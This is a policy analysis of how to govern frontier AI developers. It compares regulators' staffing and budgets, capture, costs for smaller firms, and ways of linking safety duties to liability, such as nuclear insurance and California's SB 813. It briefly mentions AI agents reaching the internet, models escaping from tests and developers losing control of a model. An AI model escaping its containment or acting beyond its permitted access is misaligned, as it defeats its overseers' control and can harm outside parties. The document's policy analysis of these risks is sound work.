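*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) examined five proposals for governing AI. Four assumed that government had enough technical talent, and four assumed that a working industry of outside auditors existed. Both assumptions are doubtful. Auditors often lack independence, and the standards they would apply are poorly defined.

CAISI had about $15 million for the 2026 financial year, a third of it from a temporary loan. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that the centre needs $26 million a year for a limited version of its work and $84 million to do everything the government has asked of it. The president requested $27 million for 2027. If the United States spent the same share of its government budget on this work as Britain does, CAISI would receive $850 million.

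Those estimates cover testing, standards and advice. Supervising managers' decisions would cost more. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, including a salary of $195,200, so a permanent team of 20 at each of five developers would cost $35 million a year, not counting computing and secure offices. That is about 1% of the minimum average annual AI spending for a single company to count as a very large developer under the proposed FRONTIER Act. The public cost is therefore small compared with the industry's spending, but few experts may want the job at a government salary.

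Money alone would not give the centre influence. Transformer reports that no company or federal official has to follow the centre's advice, and that the White House removed a new director after four days. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House urging it to allow publication where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), by November the centre had a new name but still no permanent leader, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House. Some people hope this arrangement will bring the centre more attention and money, while critics fear that politicians will alter or suppress its findings.

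Europe has stronger powers but also lacks staff. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 people when those powers began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that supervising the most capable models will probably take more than 150 people, and that the EU's rigid pay scales slow recruitment.

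AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that the office is expanding by 38 people, though the other counts may already include some of them. A panel of 60 independent experts also supports the office and national authorities, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

Legal powers can narrow the information gap before the office has enough staff, though someone still has to read developers' answers and notice what is missing. In late August the office sent developers its first formal requests for information, some about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can fine companies for misleading answers and test a model itself if the answers are inadequate.

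A duty can also lapse if the regulator is short of staff. The American AI Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in November, would require developers to let the National Security Agency review powerful models before release. If the agency did not finish within 30 days, or 60 with an extension, the developer could release the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. OpenAI proposed a similar deadline for reviews by CAISI. Khan objects that such a rule is weakest when reviewers are busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission.

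### When developers write their own tests

Regulators who depend on developers for expertise may come to see safety as the developers do. Economists call this capture, and it can happen without bribery. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would work with developers on measuring recursive self-improvement and rely partly on figures the developers supply. Khan argues that whoever defines the measure largely decides what counts as dangerous, even if the statute is neutral.

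To remedy this, she would let companies contribute, but the government would publish the methods, have independent experts check them, and make the final decision. She also wants limits on people moving between developers and the regulator. Those limits would make it harder for the regulator to hire, because much of the necessary experience exists only at the companies.

Private auditors have an even closer tie to the developer, since it pays them. Khan suggests that government staff could assess roughly five leading developers directly, which might be quicker than creating and licensing an auditing industry. This would remove the auditor's commercial motive to please the developer but make the government's independence more important. American companies that distrust the administration might prefer a private assessor.

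### Smaller and open-weight developers

Compliance costs can protect large companies from competition. Khan compares audits and reviews before release to a tollbooth that a start-up must pass when it begins building frontier models. The size of this effect depends on where lawmakers set the threshold for the rules to apply and who pays for compliance.

Suppose an audit, a safety team and legal advice cost $10 million a year. A company that spends $10 billion on AI over three years would pay about 0.3% of that spending, but one that spends $1 billion would pay about 3%. The actual cost will depend partly on regulations that officials have yet to write. Smaller AI developers could face the same problem as some small listed companies, for which accounting controls under Sarbanes-Oxley cost more than investors thought they were worth.

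Another drawback of vague principles is uncertainty, which Schuett and colleagues assume developers can tolerate because they have millions of customers and are worth billions of dollars. A new competitor may have neither advantage and might prefer a precise rule, even a less sensible one. Exempting such a company altogether would be risky if its model could do as much damage as a larger company's.

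Open-weight developers publish their models for others to run, so they cannot see most of what users do. Khan notes that a duty to report incidents after release would therefore hardly affect them. If the law instead required them to monitor every user, none of them could comply. Lawmakers can avoid both problems by focusing on what the developer does before publication, when it can still test the model and decide not to publish.

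Liability costs a small developer less at first than governance duties do, though the developer may need expensive insurance to reassure investors. Without insurance, it is likely to be unable to pay the damages it owes.

### Moving abroad

A developer could not avoid strict rules by moving its headquarters if the rules apply to everyone selling in a market, as those in the EU's AI Act do. The EU can cut off access to its market, so an American or Chinese developer has to weigh the cost of complying against the revenue it would lose by leaving.

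Rules about internal tests are easier to escape. Larkfield could move its dangerous tests to a country with fewer rules while keeping its offices and customers where they are. To prevent this, a law would have to cover tests by any company that sells in the market, wherever the tests take place. Inspectors might then need another government's permission to visit the test sites.

Political pressure may matter more than relocation. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Dagens PS that the American administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. Liability has a milder version of the problem, because victims can often sue a foreign company where the harm occurred but may struggle to collect if its assets are elsewhere. There is little evidence on how many frontier developers would move.

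### Slow courts and few precedents

Liability avoids some of these difficulties because the parties bring their own experts and no agency has to inspect every company. But courts can take a long time to give developers guidance. In late November 2026, 19 months after the shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI was still asking the court to dismiss the claims against it. A ruling on whether the company was careless could be years away, and the parties may settle first, as happened in the *Garcia* case over a child's suicide.

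Settlements can also distort the law. A developer that expects to face many similar suits has a reason to settle those likely to set an unfavorable precedent and fight those it expects to win. Courts would then set more of their precedents in cases where the developer's position is strong. Because there are so few frontier developers, a few settlements could remove most of the useful test cases.

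Until courts interpret it, "reasonable care" is about as vague as a principle that AI should be "safe and secure". A large developer may cope with either standard, but under the principle a competent regulator can tell Larkfield before a test that its precautions are inadequate. Khan objects to relying on liability for catastrophes because a court judgment cannot undo them.

Legislators could settle some questions in advance. Khan lists the standard of care, who may sue, and whether following the rules protects a company or merely counts as evidence of care. Writing definitions can be slow too. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later American officials still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

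### The main trade-offs

| Issue | Governance duties | Strengthened liability |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Can cover internal tests | Negligence may apply, but product liability usually does not |
| Poorly understood risks | Can require companies to investigate | Gives little guidance and may discourage investigation |
| Fast-changing practice | Broad duties adapt, but detailed rules go out of date | Courts can apply current standards, but only after a delay |
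| Catastrophes | Apply beforehand, if officials can judge the precautions | Comes too late, and the company may be unable to pay |
| Common, smaller harms | Officials cannot check every use | Works well if victims can identify the developer and prove their case |
| Public expertise | Needs skilled staff, at perhaps $26 million to $84 million a year for CAISI's current tasks alone | Needs fewer officials, but victims must pay for experts |
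| Influence of large developers | They may shape the tests and hire the regulator's staff | They may settle cases that could set costly precedents |
| Smaller developers | Fixed costs take a larger share of their budgets | Costs less at first, but deters little if they cannot pay |
| Open-weight models | Can require tests before publication, but not full monitoring afterwards | Harm may be hard to trace |
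| Moving abroad | Market rules still apply, but internal tests may escape them | Victims may win but be unable to collect |

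## Can governance duties and liability be combined?

Lawmakers can use governance duties and liability together, and in Shavell's models this is usually better than using either alone. But in those models, the two are separate rules that apply to the same company. Real laws often link them, so that how well a company performs its duties affects what it owes after an accident. The table shows four ways of linking them and how each might affect Larkfield, the invented developer.

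| Link | What the law does | What Larkfield gains from funding its isolation team |
|---|---|---|
| Breach as evidence | Lets victims use a broken safety duty to prove carelessness | A stronger defence if someone sues |
| Compliance defence | Reduces or removes liability if the company had good procedures | Lower damages, or none |
| Failure-to-prevent offence | Makes the company guilty of an offence by someone acting for it, unless its procedures were good enough | A defence to a criminal charge |
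| Compulsory insurance | Makes the company buy cover, so an insurer has money at stake | A lower premium, if the insurer can tell that the team works |

### A broken duty as evidence of carelessness

Courts already tend to treat a breach of a safety statute as evidence of negligence, and a legislature can make this explicit. Suppose the law requires an independent check before every dangerous test. Larkfield skips the check, and a worm escapes and does $1 billion of damage. If the breach raises the victims' chance of winning from 40% to 80%, Larkfield's expected damages rise from $400 million to $800 million. That increase is 400 times the largest fine California can seek for one violation of SB 53.

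This works best for narrow duties. A jury can decide whether somebody checked the machines, but would find it much harder to decide whether Larkfield's governance was adequate.

A legislature could give special weight only to breaches of the legal minimum, to avoid giving companies another reason to promise less in their safety frameworks.

### Failing to prevent bribery and fraud

Under section 7 of Britain's Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business. Prosecutors do not have to show that any senior manager knew. The company can defend itself only by proving that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery, so the burden of proof falls on the party that has the records. Government guidance sets out six principles for these procedures, including risk assessment, checks on business partners and commitment from senior managers.

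Skansen Interiors, a London refurbishment firm with about 30 employees, put this defence to a jury in 2018. It had discovered the bribes itself, stopped a further payment and gone to the police. It had no specific policy on bribery but argued that a firm of its size did not need one. The jury convicted it, though the judge imposed no penalty because Skansen had stopped trading. Other small firms could reasonably conclude that they should write down their procedures, but they might also conclude that reporting a crime is risky.

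Larger companies have often settled instead. Rolls-Royce agreed in 2017 to pay British authorities about £500 million, and prosecutors suspended the charges. Such settlements have left courts with few chances to explain what counts as adequate.

The evidence on how companies responded is mixed. The economist Stefan Zeume found that British companies doing business in very corrupt countries lost market value when the Act passed and later expanded more slowly there. This suggests some companies cut back on risky business as well as adding procedures.

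Smaller firms seem to have done less. In a British government survey of 500 small and medium-sized exporters, published in 2015, about two-thirds knew of the Act and roughly 40% had procedures to prevent bribery. Only a third had assessed their bribery risk, so some had adopted procedures without working out what they needed to prevent. Neither study measured how many bribes companies paid.

Since 1 September 2025, large organisations in Britain have also been liable for failing to prevent fraud that is meant to benefit them or their clients. An organisation counts as large if it meets two of three tests: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. It has a defence if its procedures were reasonable, or if it was reasonable to have none. So far, the visible response has been preparation, such as new risk assessments and staff training. It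 may take years to learn more, since a similar tax evasion offence took effect in 2017 and the first company was charged only in 2025.

A legislature could make Larkfield guilty of an offence if one of its models broke into an outsider's computers, unless Larkfield had reasonable procedures to prevent this. The legislature would need to define the offence by what the model did, because British failure-to-prevent offences depend on a person committing the underlying crime. Prosecutors would not have to identify a guilty person, and Larkfield would have to explain why it turned down the isolation team. The hospitals would still have to sue for compensation.

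### Credit at sentencing

American courts reduce a company's fine if it had an effective programme to prevent crime. Under federal sentencing guidelines dating from 1991, the court sets a base fine and then gives the company a culpability score, which starts at five points. If the base fine is $100 million and nothing else changes the score, the company faces a fine of $100 million to $200 million. An effective programme takes off three points, which lowers the range to between $40 million and $80 million.

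A company that promptly reports its own crime, cooperates fully and accepts responsibility loses five points, which brings the fine down to between $5 million and $20 million even if it had no programme. The guidelines therefore reward reporting more generously than prevention. This makes some sense because a court can verify a report more easily than it can judge a programme.

According to the US Sentencing Commission, courts gave the credit for prevention to only 11 of the nearly 5,000 organisations sentenced between 1992 and 2021. Prosecutors often settle with companies that have good programmes, or decline to charge them, so the low number doesn't prove that programmes fail. But this means that prosecutors make most of the important decisions in private, and they also face the difficulty Krawiec described in telling real programmes from cosmetic ones.

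One advantage of a reduced fine over a complete defence is that the company still pays something for an accident. Larkfield would have a reason to set up the isolation team and another to make sure it worked.

### Compulsory insurance and nuclear power

A law could require Larkfield to carry liability insurance. The insurer would then have its own reason to inspect the company, since it would have to pay for Larkfield's accidents. Insurers encouraged safer fuel tanks in Michigan by charging more to cover old ones. But the law would achieve little if nobody sold the insurance. Insurers would find AI much harder to price than fuel tanks, and since January 2026 American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from ordinary liability policies.

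The policy limit also matters. If Larkfield's insurance covered only the first $10 billion of damage, Larkfield's $200 million precaution against a $1 trillion catastrophe would save the insurer an average of $8 million a year. The insurer could not offer a discount large enough to pay for the precaution. Compulsory insurance is therefore better suited to accidents that are more likely and whose damage falls mostly within the policy limit.

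The United States combines licensing and inspection of nuclear reactors with compulsory insurance. A company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run a reactor, and the NRC stations inspectors at every operating plant. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because companies were unwilling to build reactors if an accident could bankrupt them. An operator must now buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, reactor operators nationwide must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion.

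The industry owes nothing beyond that total, although Congress has committed to consider further compensation. In return for this cap, if the NRC declares an accident extraordinary, operators give up the defence that they took reasonable care. This makes their liability close to strict, and money is set aside to pay victims.

Each operator may have to pay for the others' accidents, so it has a reason to care how they run their plants. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO's inspectors, some of them borrowed from other operators, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The industry's mutual insurer has used these grades in setting premiums.

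At a typical American plant, automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, so it is hard to say how much of the decline was due to INPO. Peer pressure had limits. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the NRC shut it down in 1987, after operators were caught sleeping on duty. The owner replaced its top managers only after the shutdown.

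If five AI developers each had to contribute up to $10 billion after a catastrophe at any of them, Larkfield would have a reason to ask how its rivals isolate their tests. But AI developers compete directly and may not want a rival's engineers looking around. American utilities could share their methods without losing customers because they mostly served separate regions when they set up INPO. The fund would also hold at most $50 billion, which is 5% of a $1 trillion loss.

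### Certification in exchange for protection

Dean Ball proposes a voluntary bargain in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers against them once a year. A certified developer would not be liable in tort when someone misused its model and caused harm. It would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the private body withdrew the certification.

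The protection would not cover Larkfield's worm, because Ball would keep developers liable for harm from their own use of a model, including tests. The protection might cover the Florida State University claims if the court treated the gunman's use of ChatGPT as misuse.

Ball wants several private bodies to compete, which could tempt developers to pick the most lenient. To prevent this, the commission could revoke the licence of a body that ignored violations, and every developer certified by that body would lose its protection. This would give careful developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers. But the commission might hesitate to do this. If one body had certified three of the five largest developers, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits because of one company's failure.

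Ball also suggests weaker versions, such as limiting the protection to incidents with less than $500 million in property damage. Above that amount, the law could presume that the developer took reasonable care but let victims prove otherwise, or it could offer no protection.

Illinois's SB 3444 would instead have protected developers from claims over the largest harms. According to Fortune (2026), these harms were death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, including harm from biological or nuclear weapons. Under Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a developer would have been protected only if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

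A developer whose model caused $900 million in property damage could therefore have owed the full amount, while one whose model caused $1.1 billion might have owed nothing. Liability already gives Larkfield too little reason to take its $200 million precaution, and SB 3444 would have removed that reason entirely unless skipping the precaution was reckless.

OpenAI supported the bill, but Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez, an Anthropic executive, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". On 22 May 2026 the Illinois Senate sent the bill back to the committee that assigns bills, and it had gone no further by mid-June. Illinois legislators passed a different bill that spring, SB 315, which requires audits. Both companies supported it.

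### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

SB 813 began in 2025 as a version of Ball's bargain. California's attorney general would have chosen private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the defendant would have had a complete defence unless its misconduct was intentional. This defence went further than Ball's proposal because it wasn't limited to misuse and protected even reckless companies.

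The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a company that puts certified self-driving software in its cars despite noticing serious safety problems. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the pedestrian's family could not recover damages from the company or the software's developer. The state could revoke the certifier's status, but that would not compensate the family.

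The bill also gave the attorney general little control over certifiers. The attorney general could not change an applicant's plan, and each certifier would have audited its own independence. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier. Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his proposal, though he presents it as his own view.

In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the complete defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. Victims could have rebutted this presumption with evidence. Later versions of the bill dropped the presumption too.

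GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The law requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. Developers don't have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an auditor's examination of the system under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Failure to meet one of those standards cannot by itself make a company liable.

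| Version of SB 813 | Effect of certification or an audit on a lawsuit | What victims could still do |
|---|---|---|
| As first proposed | Complete defence for anyone sued over a certified model | Prove intentional misconduct |
| As amended in April 2025 | Presumption that the developer took due care | Produce evidence that it did not |
| As signed in 2026 | The audit is relevant evidence | Argue negligence as before |

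The signed version probably changes lawsuits very little. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued against the original bill, saying that courts can already consider whether a company met good safety standards. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, the meaning of the clause is unclear, but an audit may help a company defend itself. An audit could also help the victims. If the auditor had warned Larkfield that nobody was checking its test machines, the hospitals' lawyers would want to use the report as evidence.

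### Certainty or paper compliance

Supporters of a liability shield want developers to know in advance what the law expects. Ball fears that judges and juries with no expertise in AI would set the first real standards, and that the facts of the first case would shape them. He thinks one bad ruling could delay the American industry by months while it competes with China. Claimants also tend to sue whoever has the most money, which may not be the company most at fault.

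He adds that tort law compensates people inefficiently because, by most estimates, victims receive only about half of the money awarded and the rest goes to lawyers and administration. The federal scheme for people injured by vaccines, which largely replaces lawsuits, pays out about 85%. But Ball's proposal includes no such scheme, so a victim of misuse who could not sue the developer might get nothing.

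Ball also compares AI with telephones and electricity. If a criminal uses a telephone to commit fraud, the victims cannot sue the phone company. As he acknowledges, many industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America. His comparison therefore supports protecting AI developers only once they face similarly strong regulation, but he would make certification voluntary.

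Critics argue that a shield encourages companies to do only what certification requires. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned of a "check-the-box" approach, in which a certified developer would have little financial reason to look for new dangers. It also pointed out that a company using a certified product would have a reason not to examine it, because knowing about a danger might make the company's conduct look intentional. Certifiers competing for customers might also lower their standards.

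These objections are strongest against the first version of SB 813. Ball's exception for gross negligence would keep some pressure on developers, as would a presumption that victims could overcome. But a certificate should carry legal weight only if certifiers can recognise a dangerous company. Trade groups opposing a related California bill described AI auditing as "virtually non-existent", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). They were arguing against the bill, but their point is an equally good argument against letting audits defeat lawsuits. Experience with workplace safety programmes and food-safety plans suggests that companies can satisfy an untrained inspector with documents.

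Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, opposes any liability shield for developers. The plan in ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would require developers to meet federal safety standards and pass regular examinations, but passing would never create immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption in their favour. A developer could still show the jury its results. ARI would give private examiners some protection from lawsuits while the government was examining the same risks, but would reduce that protection once the public depended mainly on the private examiners' work.

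### Protecting companies that report their own problems

Ramakrishnan argues that no change to liability rules can fully eliminate developers' reluctance to look for dangers. Legislators can reduce this reluctance by protecting reporting while leaving companies responsible for the harm.

In American aviation, a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to a programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The protection does not apply to crimes or accidents. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. A similar programme for AI could have encouraged OpenAI's staff to report the agents that reached the internet in May 2026, before anyone was hurt.

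ARI would protect developers that correct errors in their own filings in good faith, and would never penalise a developer merely for a truthful disclosure. A regulator could still act on the danger disclosed. If Larkfield reported that nobody had checked its last three tests, the regulator could order it to start checking but could not fine it just for reporting this.

Lawsuits are harder to deal with, because a report that helps the regulator may also help victims sue. Federal law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in suits for damages, but the parties can still prove the underlying facts with other evidence. Legislators could apply the same rule to Larkfield's reports to an AI regulator. The hospitals could still demand test logs and question engineers.

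Ramakrishnan suggests another change that would make victims less dependent on such documents. If a model does something closely resembling a serious wrong by a human, he would let the case go to a jury even without further proof that the developer was careless. The hospitals could then begin their case with what the worm did, and Larkfield would have a reason to produce its safety records in its own defence.

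### Federal laws that displace state claims

Most tort law is state law, so Congress could shield developers from liability by overriding it. A federal law can override state claims even if its text seems to preserve them. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the US Supreme Court blocked a suit over a car without an airbag because federal regulators had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of safety devices. The statute provided that compliance did not exempt manufacturers from liability, but the Court held that this claim conflicted with the regulators' plan.

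Nuclear law has left more room for state claims. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Court held that a jury could award punitive damages under state law to the estate of a worker contaminated with plutonium, even though federal law barred states from writing their own nuclear safety rules.

The FRONTIER Act's current wording leaves general state laws in force. To avoid a dispute like *Geier*, Congress could declare that the federal standards are minimums and that meeting them does not decide a negligence claim. Under a similar proposal from ARI, complying with a federal duty would satisfy a state duty only if the federal duty covered the same conduct and protected the public at least as well. The proposal would not shield developers from state liability.

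Developers would still face different juries in different states. If Congress thought that too uncertain, it could set a national standard of care for negligence suits without abolishing the suits.

### What a regulator could do first

California is starting with rules for auditors. An executive order requires the state to publish its criteria for verification organisations by May 2027, and from 2029 anyone carrying out an AI audit covered by the new laws must be registered. The order also asked for advice, by mid-November 2026, on placing these organisations inside frontier developers and on requiring reports when a developer loses control of a model. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) takes a more cautious first step, ordering a study of whether a framework for such organisations is feasible.

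ARI would have government examiners conduct all the examinations at first. Once a federal official certified that capable private examiners existed for a particular risk, such as cyberattacks, the developer would choose one to work alongside the government. Later, two private examiners would assess each risk, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government. Officials would always conduct some examinations themselves, which would let them notice if a private examiner was too lenient. Developers would pay the examiners through a fund run by the regulator.

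However, this plan needs expert officials from the beginning, and the United States has few. A regulator with few experts could start with measures that require little technical judgment. It could require developers to report every escape from a test, harmless or not, protect the staff who report them, and have an independent person check the isolation of test machines. Courts could immediately treat a breach of the isolation rule as evidence of negligence, because a jury can understand the rule.

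Inspectors could then use the reports to compare developers and turn the best practices into more demanding standards. They could also test private auditors by repeating some of their audits. Legislators could introduce compulsory insurance at the same time, with a low minimum that rises as insurers learn to price the risk.

Rewards for compliance should come after this, because until then nobody can tell which procedures deserve them. A regulator could begin by reducing fines for developers that did well in inspections. If auditors proved reliable, legislators might add, for common, smaller harms, a presumption of reasonable care that victims could overcome with evidence. The case for a complete defence against claims over catastrophes is much weaker, since a mistaken certificate would do the most damage in those cases.

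A shield granted at the start would also be hard to remove, because companies and their investors would come to rely on it. Congress gave the Price-Anderson Act a ten-year term because it expected private insurers to learn to cover nuclear accidents. It has since renewed the Act repeatedly, most recently until the end of 2065.
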